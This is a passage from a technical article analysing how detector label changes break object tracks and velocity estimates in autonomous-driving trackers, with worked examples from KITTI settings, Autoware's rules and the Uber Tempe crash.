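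Under CORT's rules, the tracker in the example confirms a new track after five frames. The bus label lasts only three, so the tracker never confirms the bus track and deletes it when the detector returns to "car". Meanwhile, it uses predictions to move the car's track forward. If the track lifetime is longer than three frames and the predicted position is close enough, the car keeps its identity and velocity. If the bus label had lasted long enough for confirmation, the tracker would have listed a car and a bus in almost the same place until the car track's lifetime ran out.

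The paper's results on the KITTI recordings weakly suggest that using one common assignment reduces identity switches. A version of CORT that matched objects by box overlap alone switched identities 256 times for cars and 348 times for people. BYTEtrack, which also matches by overlap but uses one common assignment, switched them 242 and 324 times. The difference is 6 to 7 percent, but the two trackers differ in other ways, and the counts do not show which switches followed a label change. The full version of CORT, which also compares appearance, had fewer switches than BYTEtrack in both classes.

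### Changes of motion model

A tracker can keep an object's identity through a label change and still lose its velocity estimate. In a tracker with a separate Kalman filter for each class, a change from pedestrian to bicycle switches the object to a different filter. If the software starts that filter from the latest detection alone, the velocity estimate resets to zero and its uncertainty to the starting value. If it instead copies the old position and velocity, the new filter needs starting values only for quantities the old one did not estimate, such as turning rate.

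A velocity copied from the old motion model may not fit the new one. Some vehicle models allow motion only along the length of the box, because cars do not move sideways. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a vehicle and aligns the box with the lane, such a model cannot represent her movement across the road. Over the next few frames, the filter may lower its estimate of her sideways speed, even though every detection shows her walking.

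### Duplicate boxes with different labels

A detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one object. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and removes others that overlap it heavily. *QDTrack* (Fischer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) notes that most detectors do this only within each class. A detector can therefore output two boxes in the same place for a person with a bicycle, one labelled "pedestrian" and the other "bicycle".

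In a tracker without a class gate, both boxes can match the same track. The unmatched box may start a second track. If the matched box changes from frame to frame, the track moves between the two box centres. With 0.1 seconds between frames, a 0.3-metre difference between the centres looks like a speed of 3 metres per second. In a tracker with a class gate, each box can support its own track, and the planner may receive two road users with different predicted paths.

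Duplicate boxes also lower QDTrack's match score, which is the average of two shares. The first compares the track with all other tracks that the detection might belong to, and the second compares the detection with all other detections that the track might match. When two almost identical boxes surround one person, each box's second share is about half, so its score falls from about 1 to about 0.75.

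When *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* added duplicate removal on BDD100K, IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker maintains identities, rose from 48.5 to 50.4 on average across classes. For pedestrians, it fell from 58.8 to 58.3. Duplicates affect identity in this tracker, but the result doesn't show that removing them helps every class.

### A surviving track with no history

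A track can keep its identity and an accurate velocity through a label change and still be of little use to the path predictor, as may have happened in Tempe. A test that counts identity switches would not detect this problem.

How much a label change impairs prediction depends on the predictor's inputs. If the predictor takes the current velocity from the tracker, it can still extend a straight path. If it calculates speed from stored positions and discards those with an old label, it has to wait for at least two new positions. A neural network trained on a second or more of past movement may receive blank values, and its output then depends on how its developers represented missing history during training.

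### How confirmation and lifetime settings determine the gap

Suppose an object's label changes once and stays changed, and a class gate stops the new detections from matching the old track. Let C be the confirmation count and L the track lifetime, both in frames. The tracker continues the old track on predictions for L frames, and it accepts the new track once the first new detection has been followed by C more matches.

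If C is greater than L, the object disappears from the list for C − L frames. Weng and colleagues used C = 3 and L = 2 on KITTI, which gives a gap of one frame, or 0.1 seconds. If L is greater than C, the two tracks overlap for L − C frames. At ten frames a second, Autoware's default lifetime of 1.0 second gives L = 10, so with C = 3 the same person would appear twice for seven frames.

Both results assume that the tracker reports tracks with no current match. *SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) treats the decision to output a track as separate from the decisions to create and delete it. If a tracker withholds unmatched tracks, the gap lasts for all C frames. With C = 3, that is 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres.

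After a label change breaks a track, the tracker takes longer to recover the object's velocity than to report the object again. Weng and colleagues start a confirmed track from its latest detection alone, so the earlier detections that confirmed it are not used to estimate its initial velocity.

The tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) deletes a track that stays unmatched beyond a set lifetime, on the assumption that the object has left the scene. But after a label change, the object may still be in plain view, and the detector may still be reporting it in every frame under the new label.

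The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) sets out the rules of SORT, the tracker on which many later ones build. Bewley, Ge and colleagues introduced SORT in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) and set its track lifetime to one frame. They considered constant velocity a poor model of real motion and did not aim to recover lost objects. They also passed the tracker only detections labelled "person" with a probability above 50 percent. A single frame labelled "bicycle" therefore removes a pedestrian from the input and ends her track. When the "person" label returns, she has a new identity and a velocity of zero.

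With the running score in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a track at the maximum score falls to zero after ten unmatched frames, and a track with a score of 0.9 falls to zero after three. A label change can therefore end the track of a person who has just stepped into view much sooner than that of a person the tracker has followed for several seconds.

Repeated label changes can keep a tracker from ever confirming a track, even if the detector finds the person in every frame. This would happen with the same KITTI settings and a strict class gate if the label alternated between pedestrian and bicycle every three frames. Each three-frame run would give a candidate track its initial detection and two further matches, but confirmation requires three further matches. The candidate would then have no match for the next three frames and be deleted, because it can survive only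 two frames without one.

Deleting tracks too early causes most identity switches in some 3D trackers. In Waymo's recordings, Pang and colleagues found that early deletion caused 95 percent of identity switches for vehicles and 91 percent for pedestrians. Matching the wrong object caused the rest. They attribute many of the early deletions to sparse lidar points and objects hiding one another, but do not report what share came from label changes. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) also attributes identity switches almost entirely to early deletion. These results show that the track lifetime setting strongly affects identity switches, whatever caused the missing match.

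### When a Kalman filter bridges the gap

Cittadini and colleagues suggest reducing unstable labels by raising the score a detection needs to reach the tracker. They accept that the tracker would then miss more detections, but argue that a Kalman filter can compensate for some of them once a track is confirmed.

The argument is sound for a short gap. Suppose the filter's velocity estimate for a pedestrian is wrong by 0.2 metres per second. After three missed frames at ten frames a second, this error shifts the predicted position by only 0.06 metres. The next detection will almost certainly match the track if its label permits it.

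A track survives a wrong label only if it is already confirmed, because CORT deletes a tentative track that fails to match. In the car-and-bus example, Cittadini and colleagues describe the car as appearing at the first frame, but they assume that the tracker is already following it. If the car were new, its track would still be tentative two frames later, and the wrong label would end it.

The detector must also return to a label that the old track accepts before the tracker deletes that track. If a person's label changes permanently from "bicycle" to "pedestrian", a strict gate blocks every later match to the old track. The Kalman filter then continues the old track accurately until the tracker deletes it, but this does not help the new track.

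A change in the object's motion can also make the prediction wrong. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops at the start of a one-second gap, the predicted position is 1.4 metres too far forward by the end. That exceeds the 1-metre matching limit that Weng and colleagues used for pedestrians on KITTI. Cittadini and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a car's motion changes while it is hidden, so its predicted box may overlap the wrong car when it reappears.

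Even when a match preserves an object's identity, it may leave the velocity wrong and the path outdated. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) shows that SORT's estimated direction can still differ considerably from the true one after the tracker finds an object again. Designers usually set the filter to allow only small changes in velocity, so one new detection is not enough to correct the direction.

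Raising the score threshold can also create gaps, because a detector that splits its score between two classes may leave both below the threshold. Pang and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.5 in which an object scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in five successive frames. The track ends in the fourth frame, and the object gets a new identity in the fifth.

### What a reset does to the velocity estimate

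Two positions are enough to calculate a speed, but not an accurate one. Fitting a straight line to more positions averages out their errors. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the frames are Δt apart, the standard error of the velocity from n positions is

(σ/Δt) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

The error falls quickly as n grows, because each added position provides another measurement and lengthens the distance between the first and last positions. The table uses σ = 0.2 metres and Δt = 0.1 seconds for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second. The values for the chance of a wrong direction also rest on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution.

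| Positions since the reset | Standard error (m/s) | Chance that the fitted direction is wrong | Average estimate from a filter that starts at zero (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 31% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | Less than 0.1% | 1.34 |

The last column shows why a walking person can appear to stand still after a reset. A new Kalman filter starts with a velocity of zero and combines it with the speed fitted to the detections. The smaller the uncertainty assigned to the zero, the more weight it gets. The column assumes a starting uncertainty of s = 1 metre per second and a constant true velocity. The filter then multiplies the fitted speed by s² ÷ (s² + standard error²). With two positions, this factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 8), so the filter reports a ninth of the real speed on average.

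A larger starting uncertainty removes most of this bias, but the estimate then has nearly the full random error in the second column. Bewley and colleagues chose large values because the velocity is unknown when a track begins. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) still starts tracks at zero mean velocity and gives a high variance to the values that are initially uncertain. The zero is therefore a placeholder, but a planner that uses the velocity without its uncertainty will treat the zero as a measurement.

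If the label changes every five frames and each change erases the history, the number of usable positions rises from one to five and then drops back to one. In one frame out of five, the tracker has only one position and cannot estimate speed. The standard error never falls below 0.63 metres per second, or 45 percent of walking speed, no matter how long the person stays in view. Without a reset, the same detector would have supplied 20 positions after two seconds, and the error would have been 0.08 metres per second. If the label changes every three frames, the smallest error is 1.41 metres per second, about as large as the walking speed.

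Starting a track at zero velocity can cause another reset. Pang and colleagues note that predicted and detected boxes often do not overlap at the beginning of a track. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian moves 0.14 metres between frames, so a box 0.6 metres long still overlaps its previous position. At two frames a second, the rate in nuScenes, she moves 0.7 metres and the boxes do not overlap. A tracker that requires overlap would then start another track at zero velocity, even though her label had not changed again.

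These figures assume that the person walks in a straight line at constant speed, the detector finds her in every frame, and a reset erases everything. The errors are proportional to σ, so a detector accurate to 0.05 metres would have a quarter of the standard error in each row. A real detector's errors are often similar from one frame to the next, which can make estimates from short histories more accurate than the formula predicts, but a new label may also shift the centre of the box, which the formula doesn't include. Some detectors estimate velocity from several frames of data, and a tracker that accepts their estimate can recover faster.

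### What an analysis of the rules can establish

A single sequence of labels is enough to prove that a design can fail. Under the settings above, a repeating pattern of three pedestrian frames followed by three bicycle frames prevents confirmation, and a developer can run it as a software test. The same reasoning can also rule out a failure. If association does not use the label, a label change cannot block a match directly, though it may still do so by altering the box.

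This kind of proof applies only to the rules the engineer examined. Production software may differ from a published algorithm, and a learned tracker may have no explicit class gate to inspect. In that case, the engineer has to feed the tracker altered labels and observe the output.

The rules also contain no information about how often a label changes or how long each wrong label lasts. With a confirmation count of three and a lifetime of two, a wrong label that lasts one frame may do no harm, while one that lasts three frames can end a track. Those durations have to be measured from recorded drives, along with the distance to the object each time, because there may be enough time to rebuild the velocity estimate after a reset at 80 metres but not at 15 metres.

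## Analysis of system designs that keep an object's history

A system can keep an object's history even if the detector's labels stay unstable. Designers have four main remedies, all in the tracker. The tracker can ignore labels when it matches detections to tracks, or soften their effect with a mismatch penalty or groups of interchangeable labels. It can also keep a probability for each class on the track and update it with every detection, or run several motion models on the same object in parallel. Uber's fix after Tempe acts later, in the path predictor, and needs a surviving track to supply the object's earlier positions.

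### Association that ignores labels

A tracker can match objects without using their class labels. According to its design document on data association, Autoware.Auto, a predecessor of today's Autoware, computes a Mahalanobis distance for each track-detection pair, then solves for the best one-to-one assignment. The association settings in its source code concern distance and the ratio of areas. If a tracker uses only these quantities, a label change from "bicycle" to "car" can't block a match unless it also changes the position or size of the box.

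The drawback appears when road users are close together. Suppose a pedestrian and a cyclist pass each other, and the tracker predicts that they will be 0.4 metres apart. Her new box appears 0.25 metres from her predicted position, towards his, and his new box appears 0.2 metres from his predicted position, towards hers. Her box is then 0.15 metres from his predicted position, and his box is 0.2 metres from her predicted position. If position errors have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 metres, a suitable mismatch score for a distance d is d² ÷ (2σ²). The correct pairing scores 0.78 + 0.50 = 1.28, and the swapped pairing scores 0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78. The tracker picks the pairing with the lower score, so it swaps them and gives the pedestrian the cyclist's velocity.

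Li and colleagues found that a class gate lowers association scores, but their tracker compared appearance, which can separate a cyclist from a pedestrian without a label. A simpler tracker that compares only positions can't use appearance to tell them apart, so this finding doesn't show how often these swaps would happen in such a tracker.

### Penalties for a label mismatch

A penalty lets the tracker use the label as evidence without treating it as proof. The penalty's size can be based on the detector's error rate. Suppose there are three classes, and the detector outputs the right one with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. The right label is then three times as likely as either wrong one, so a mismatch should add the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, to the score above.

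In the example, the two mismatches in the swapped pairing raise its score from 0.78 to 2.98, so the correct pairing wins with a lower score of 1.28. For a person walking alone, the penalty for one mismatch is equivalent to a position error of 0.30 metres. Her relabelled box will usually still join her track, because no other object competes for it. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time and makes each of two errors 5 percent of the time would justify a larger penalty of 2.89, equivalent to 0.48 metres.

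MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking*, a software tutorial, shows the benefit in a simulation of six targets moving in close formation. The tracker combines two costs:

overall cost = (1 − w) × motion cost + w × class cost

The simulated classifier is right 85 percent of the time, and the best results come at a weight of w = 0.7. Motion alone gives poor tracking because the targets are close together. Classification alone also works badly, since a single wrong label can cause a wrong match. The scenario is deliberately ambiguous, so this result doesn't show what weight would suit an isolated pedestrian.

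*Multiple Object Tracking in Urban Traffic Scenes with a Multiclass Object Detector* (Ooi, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test on videos of real traffic at city intersections, using a detector with eleven classes. The tracker's matching cost combined position, colour and label. The label cost was 1 if the labels differed, and otherwise 1 minus the average of the two confidence scores. Ooi and colleagues compared the tracker with and without the label cost, and the results were mixed.

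They measured multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false detections and identity mismatches) to true objects. It is negative when the errors outnumber the objects.

| Video | Road users | MOTA with labels | MOTA without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 16 | −0.188 | −0.418 |
| Sherbrooke | 20 | 0.027 | −0.002 |
| St-Marc | 28 | −0.366 | −0.275 |

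Labels improved tracking in two videos and worsened it in the third. A fourth video gave no useful results because the road users were too small for the detector to classify reliably. Ooi and colleagues conclude that labels improve tracking but that the detector's output is unreliable. They also found that label changes, commonly among pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, broke tracks because the added penalty pushed some correct matches over the tracker's limit.

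That limit was 1.5. If the tracker simply added the three costs, a pair of boxes with a position cost of 0.5 and a colour cost of 0.1 would have a total cost of 0.8 when both had the same label with a confidence of 0.8. If the labels differed, the total would be 1.6 and the tracker would reject the match. A label penalty can therefore act as a class gate whenever an object moves quickly or is partly hidden.

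The experiment is weak evidence for or against the value of labels. Removing the label cost while keeping the same limit would also have made matching more permissive, so the comparison may not isolate the label's effect. Many of the false detections that made the scores negative came from duplicate boxes, parked cars and a car on a billboard.

A tracker can also use labels to choose how to compare boxes. One tracker listed on ROS Index uses ordinary box overlap for cars, but for people it uses a variant that also counts the distance between box centres. This is because small boxes of the same person barely overlap between frames, while the variant can cause identity switches for large vehicles. If a label is wrong, the tracker may use the wrong comparison, so a person labelled "car" could fail to match even without a gate.

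MathWorks' *trackerJPDA* describes a tracker in which several detections can contribute to one track. If a detector outputs a pedestrian box and a bicycle box for the same person, such a tracker can average their positions, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the track, so the estimated position jumps less between the two centres. In a crowd, the same averaging can pull the estimate towards a neighbour's position.

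### Autoware's groups of interchangeable labels

Autoware's default assignment table sorts labels into three groups. The table is a list of 64 ones and zeros without headings, where 1 permits a pairing and 0 forbids it. The groups appear when the list is arranged in eight rows and eight columns, following the order of the label codes in *ObjectClassification*, a ROS message definition for robotics software: 0 for unknown, 1 for car, 2 for truck, 3 for bus, 4 for trailer, 5 for motorcycle, 6 for bicycle and 7 for pedestrian.

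| | Unknown | Car, truck, bus, trailer | Motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown** | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Car, truck, bus, trailer** | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| **Motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

The table is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which label belongs to the track and which to the detection. The size limits in Autoware's companion table support this reading of the order, since they rise from 12.1 square metres for a car to 36 for a truck and 60 for a bus or trailer.

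The table permits 18 of the 56 possible changes from one of the eight labels to another. These include the change from "rider" to "pedestrian" that broke a track in QDTrack, if Autoware's detector labels the rider a bicycle or motorcycle. A permitted pairing must still pass the other limits. For a pedestrian and a bicycle, the distance limit is 2 or 3 metres and the area limit is 2.0 or 2.5 square metres, depending on which label belongs to the track. A box of 2.2 square metres around a person and her bicycle could therefore pass the area limit with one label on the track and fail it with the other.

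Grouping classes helps tracks continue through label changes, but it also allows more wrong matches. A person's track can continue when her label changes to "bicycle", but it can also be matched to a parked bicycle beside her. Grouping doesn't help when a label changes to a class in another group.

### Unknown objects and the Tempe sequence

Before association, Autoware's *detection_by_tracker* module fits some clusters of lidar points labelled "unknown" to the size of an existing track so that the system keeps detecting the object. The tracker can accept the result as a detection input. This detection presumably takes its label from the track, because the assignment table would otherwise reject it. Because some clusters cover two objects and some objects are split across several clusters, overlap alone isn't a safe test of whether a cluster belongs to a track.

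*Re-Detection Module to Mitigate Tracklet Fragmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Baek, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a module for a related fault, in which a track breaks because the detector misses the object altogether.

Other settings remove duplicates. Autoware can remove an unknown track if it overlaps a track with a known label. Under the documented rules, unknown objects near a track should be kept separate if the track is slower than 1.38 metres per second and merged if it is faster than 5.5 metres per second. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second is just above the lower limit.

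Among the Tempe labels, "vehicle" corresponds to Autoware's car label and "other" to unknown. Every label change crosses a group boundary, so the assignment table alone would have blocked all of them.

| Seconds before impact | Label change | What could still preserve the track in Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Vehicle to other | Fitting the unknown cluster to the vehicle track |
| 4.2 | Other to vehicle | The vehicle track, if it is still alive |
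| 3.8 to 2.7 | Repeated changes between vehicle and other | Cluster fitting and the surviving vehicle track |
| 2.6 | Vehicle or other to bicycle | No rule links the old track to the new detection |
| 1.5 | Bicycle to other | Fitting the unknown cluster to the bicycle track |
| 1.2 | Other to bicycle | The bicycle track, unmatched for only 0.3 seconds |

Without the cluster-fitting module, the vehicle track would have had no match from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. That gap equals the default track lifetime of 1.0 second, so the track would have expired about when the vehicle label returned.

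Uber's system changed the label to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, about 0.4 seconds before the last moment at which the vehicle could have stopped within its own limits. At ten frames a second, a new bicycle track would have had about five positions by then. With the position errors assumed in the earlier calculation, the speed estimated from them would have had a standard error of 0.63 metres per second.

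Autoware might instead have kept the vehicle track. Under one setting, when two overlapping tracks both have known labels, Autoware removes the younger one if their intersection over union reaches 0.1. The vehicle track could then have continued on predictions for up to a second, past the braking deadline, with a velocity based on a longer history. But preserving the pedestrian's velocity would have been of limited use while the label was wrong, because Autoware's path predictor would still have expected her to follow a lane like a vehicle.

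This exercise applies Autoware's rules to labels from Uber's detector. Autoware's own detectors might have produced a different sequence of labels, so the result is not evidence of how Autoware would have driven in Tempe.

### A class probability carried by the track

A track can combine evidence from many frames instead of adopting each new label. Let P(c) be the probability that the object belongs to class c. After the detector outputs a label z, Bayes' rule gives

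new P(c) = P(z | c) × old P(c) ÷ S

Here P(z | c) is the probability that the detector outputs z for an object whose true class is c. Developers estimate it with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the detector gives each label to objects of each class. S is the sum of P(z | c) × old P(c) over all classes, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The detector is right with probability 0.6 and makes each of the two possible errors with probability 0.2. If all three classes start equally likely and the detector outputs vehicle, bicycle, bicycle, the probabilities change as follows.

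| Latest output | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bicycle | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The last row comes from multiplying the three likelihoods for each class. Bicycle gets 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, vehicle gets 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 and pedestrian gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Dividing bicycle's 0.072 by the total of 0.104 gives 0.69.

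This scheme can handle an output of "unknown", which leaves the probabilities unchanged if the detector is equally likely to give it for every class. A path predictor can also use the full set of probabilities instead of only the most likely label.

MathWorks demonstrates the method with two simulated camera detectors. One is right 90 percent of the time for cars and trucks but only 30 percent for bicycles and pedestrians, and the other has the opposite strengths. The fused result identifies every object correctly, with a probability of 100 percent by the end of the simulation.

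Such certainty is justified only if the errors are independent, and errors in successive frames often are not. In the worked example, suppose the second "bicycle" output repeats the first because the two images are almost identical. It adds no new evidence, so the probability of bicycle should stay at 0.43, equal to that of vehicle, but the update raises it to 0.69.

The error grows quickly with repeated outputs. Starting from equal probabilities, ten "bicycle" outputs in a row give a calculated probability of 0.99997 that the object is a bicycle. If all ten come from one misleading view, they provide only as much evidence as a single output, and the probability should be 0.60. A developer can reduce the overconfidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1 (one tenth in this example), but has to choose that power from data on how long errors last.

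Fusion also can't recover a class that the detector never outputs, unless the confusion matrix accounts for the detector's mislabelling of that class. In Tempe, the software never labelled the pedestrian correctly. With the simple error rates above, every "vehicle" or "bicycle" output would have made "pedestrian" less likely. A confusion matrix measured on people pushing bicycles might have kept the probability of "pedestrian" higher, because it would include how often the detector labels such people as bicycles.

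Smoothing also delays the recognition of real changes, and the delay grows with the time an object has spent in its earlier class. Suppose the detector labels a cyclist correctly for 100 frames, and then he gets off and walks. Even if every later output is "pedestrian", it takes another 100 frames, or ten seconds, for the two classes to become equally likely.

The system can limit this delay by allowing for a small chance of a real change in every frame. If that chance is 1 percent, split equally between the other two classes, the probability of "bicycle" levels off at 0.995 however long the cyclist rides. "Pedestrian" then becomes the most likely class in the fifth frame after he gets off, which takes half a second. But five wrong "pedestrian" outputs in a row would also make "pedestrian" the most likely class for a cyclist who is still riding.

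In an Autoware change from August 2025, quoted by the code-analysis service CodeScene (2026), the track stores class probabilities. The code multiplies the probability of a newly reported class by a gain, adds the class to the stored list, removes classes below a threshold and rescales the rest. If a tracker uses the same gain for classes already on the list, the delay before the label changes doesn't grow with the length of the history. With a gain of 0.1, for example, a track that starts as certainly a pedestrian changes to bicycle after eight consecutive bicycle outputs. In GitLab's *Add a class to track object classification*, an Autoware.Auto developer proposed a Kalman filter for the class itself.

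The August 2025 change also made tracks fade more slowly. Autoware estimates the probability that each tracked object exists, and lowers it while the track has no match. The developers lengthened the half-life of this existence probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to reduce lost tracks. After one second without a match, a track keeps 25 percent of its existence probability instead of 10 percent. However, tracks of objects that have gone also take longer to fade.

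Class fusion can't work behind a strict class gate. If the gate passes only detections labelled "vehicle" to a vehicle track, the track never receives the "bicycle" detections that should count against its label, and its estimated probability of "vehicle" rises towards 1. Association therefore has to accept detections with conflicting labels so that fusion can weigh them.

### Several motion models in parallel

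Running several motion models at once prevents the velocity reset that can follow a switch of filter. By default, Autoware tracks pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles with a tracker that runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model together. It also runs its passenger-car and large-vehicle models together. If every matched detection updates both the pedestrian and bicycle models, the bicycle model already has a velocity estimate when a pedestrian's label changes to "bicycle".

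These pairs of models match the groups in the assignment table. No pedestrian model runs alongside the vehicle models, so a pedestrian labelled "car" is handled only by models built for vehicles.

The equations in the Autoware Foundation's *Models used in this module* show how such a model can lose her speed across the road. One model assumes constant speed and a constant rate of turn, with speed v and direction ψ:

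next x = x + v × cos ψ × Δt

next y = y + v × sin ψ × Δt

One motion model can represent a person walking in any direction. The other, a kinematic bicycle model, represents a vehicle by the positions of its front and rear wheels. It treats sideways velocity as slip and reduces it exponentially. If this model tracks a pedestrian crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second and her box lies along the lane, its estimate of her crossing speed falls to 0.99 metres per second after half a second without a detection. This assumes a half-life of one second, chosen here only as an example.

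A tracker can also choose between models without using the label. An interacting multiple model filter weights each model by how well it predicts the detections. Suppose a pedestrian is walking 0.14 metres per frame. One model assumes this speed, and the other assumes that she is standing still. The typical prediction error is 0.2 metres, and both models start each frame from the same position. On average, one frame raises the weight of the walking model from 50 to only about 56 percent, and ten frames raise it to about 92 percent.

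Motion evidence therefore accumulates slowly for a pedestrian at ordinary walking speed. Until the weights settle, a combined estimate may fit neither model. With equal weights, the filter estimates a speed of 0.7 metres per second, so a pedestrian 2.8 metres from the point of conflict appears to need four seconds to reach it instead of two. Each extra model also adds computation for every track. Researchers are still studying which models to use, and *Evaluating Motion Model Hypotheses for Automotive Radar Tracking* (Andersson and Lundberg, 2026) compares several combinations in filters of this kind.

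### Learned trackers and end-to-end driving

Learned trackers can replace these hand-written rules with a neural network. *SDVTracker* supports doing so in crowds because hand-engineered association often generalises poorly there and produces poor motion estimates.

The Motional tracker that Sun described in December 2025 is a single transformer, a network that learns how strongly its inputs should influence one another. It has a separate output for creating and ending tracks. The transformer passes information among tracked objects and between those objects and new measurements. Sun argues that a chain of separate models discards information at each handover. A label is a plausible example, since a model that receives only "pedestrian" has no record that "bicycle" scored almost as high.

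Such a tracker doesn't need a separate class gate, but the label can still affect the match. In a standard transformer, each measurement's weight is proportional to the exponential of a learned score. If a changed label lowers that score by 1.10, the measurement's weight falls to a third relative to the others, just as with the mismatch penalty above. But training sets the size of this reduction, which can vary with the rest of the scene, so an engineer can't look it up as they could an entry in Autoware's table.

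Some trackers also remove the step that matches boxes between frames. *OneTrack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera-based network that carries a set of queries from one frame to the next. Each query is a list of numbers from which the network produces an object's box and confidence score. An object keeps its identity because the same query continues to represent it, so there is no pairing that a class gate could block.

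Classification is still a problem in this design. Training a detector rewards whichever query gives the most accurate box in the current frame, while training a tracker rewards the query that already represents the object, and these can be different queries. When Wang and colleagues added the tracking classification target to a detector, its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.479 to 0.432. Adding only the tracking target for box positions lowered it to 0.473.

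*OneTrack* separates the conflicting training signals, and it improved average multi-object tracking accuracy on the nuScenes test set by 3.1 percentage points over earlier trackers. The network still uses a confidence threshold of 0.2, and after an object disappears, it keeps the object's query for at most three frames. If the confidence comes from the highest class score, a person whose score is split between pedestrian and bicycle could fall below the threshold.

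Finding the cause of such a failure would be harder than it was in Tempe, where Uber's software followed a stated rule after each label change. A learned tracker's log might record only a drop in its track-management output. A developer can replay the scene with altered labels, but one replay isn't enough, because the network may respond differently when other people are nearby or something hides the object.

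End-to-end driving models extend joint training to prediction and planning. *PnPNet* (2020), an early step, trained perception and prediction together, with tracking inside the network. It recovered hidden objects, produced more complete tracks and made more accurate predictions than earlier systems. Because it still produces tracks, a developer can check whether an object kept its identity and velocity.

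A developer cannot run such a check on a driving model that produces only a planned path. The model may have no labels or tracks, but it can still fail to use a person's earlier movement. To test for this, the developer would have to alter the sensor data, for instance by hiding a bicycle's wheels in a few frames, and see whether the planned path changes.

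## Measurements on recorded data: how often labels change

To count label changes on a recorded drive, a developer needs the detector's output, a record of each object's true class, and a record that identifies the same physical object in every frame. The developer needs the second record because a "pedestrian" box followed by a "bicycle" box is a label change only if both boxes surround the same person.

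### Five measures on one short track

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 20 frames at ten frames a second, and the detector finds her in every frame. It labels her a pedestrian for 4 frames, then a bicycle for 3, a pedestrian for 6, unknown for 1, a pedestrian for 2, a bicycle for 2 and a pedestrian for the last 2. Frame 20 is the last frame in which the car can start braking and still stop in time.

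- **Label changes per object-second** is the number of changes divided by the total time for which the objects were in view. Here it is 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0.
- **Share of time under the majority label** is 14 frames out of 20, or 70 percent. A developer can calculate it without knowing the true class, so a high share doesn't mean that the label is right.
- **Longest run of a wrong label** is 3 frames, or 0.3 seconds.
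- **History losses per encounter** is the number of times the system stops using her past positions, from her first detection until she and the car can no longer collide. If the path predictor discards them at every label change, as Uber's did, there are six.
- **Age of the usable history when a decision is due** is the time from the oldest position still in use to the last moment for braking. With the same predictor, only frames 19 and 20 count, so the age is 0.1 seconds.

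Suppose a different detector also labels her correctly in 14 frames but makes its six errors in a row, giving seven frames of "pedestrian", six of "bicycle" and seven of "pedestrian". The table compares the two detectors. The rows for a class gate assume a strict gate and the KITTI settings described earlier, so a candidate needs three further matches and a track can go two frames without a match. They also assume that the tracker keeps the positions it recorded while a track was a candidate.

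| Measure | Scattered errors | One block of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the correct label | 70% | 70% |
| Label changes per object-second | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of time under the majority label | 70% | 70% |
| Longest run of a wrong label | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| History losses if every change erases history | 6 | 2 |
| History losses with a class gate | 1 | 2 |
| Age of usable history if every change erases it | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
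| Age of usable history with a class gate | 1.2 s | 0.6 s |

If every label change erases the history, the scattered errors are much worse than the block. With the position errors assumed earlier, a speed fitted to two positions has a standard error of 2.83 metres per second, compared with 0.38 for a speed fitted to the seven positions that follow the block.

A class gate reverses the order. The track continues through wrong labels that last one or two frames, so the scattered errors end it only once, during the three-frame run, whereas the six-frame block causes two resets. However, the scattered errors remove the pedestrian from the object list for four frames in a row, while the block removes her for one frame at each reset. The developer therefore can't tell from a count of label changes which detector is safer without running each detector's output through the system's own tracker and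 predictor.

In Tempe, the SUV had about 0.4 seconds of usable history when it had to start braking, and the label was wrong for the whole encounter.

A rate pooled over all objects can hide frequent label changes among the ones that matter, such as pedestrians. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues) reports an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians in each annotated frame of its dataset. If each vehicle's label changed 0.1 times a second and each pedestrian's once a second, the pooled rate would be 0.33 changes per object per second. The developer should report each class separately and group objects by their true class, because grouping by the detector's label would split an unstable object between two groups.

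### What studies have counted

Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how consistently image detectors find the same objects in adjacent video frames. They ran four pretrained detectors (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD) on 11 videos from the MOT Challenge, a set of tracking benchmarks. For a pair of adjacent frames,

consistency = (N − a − b) ÷ N

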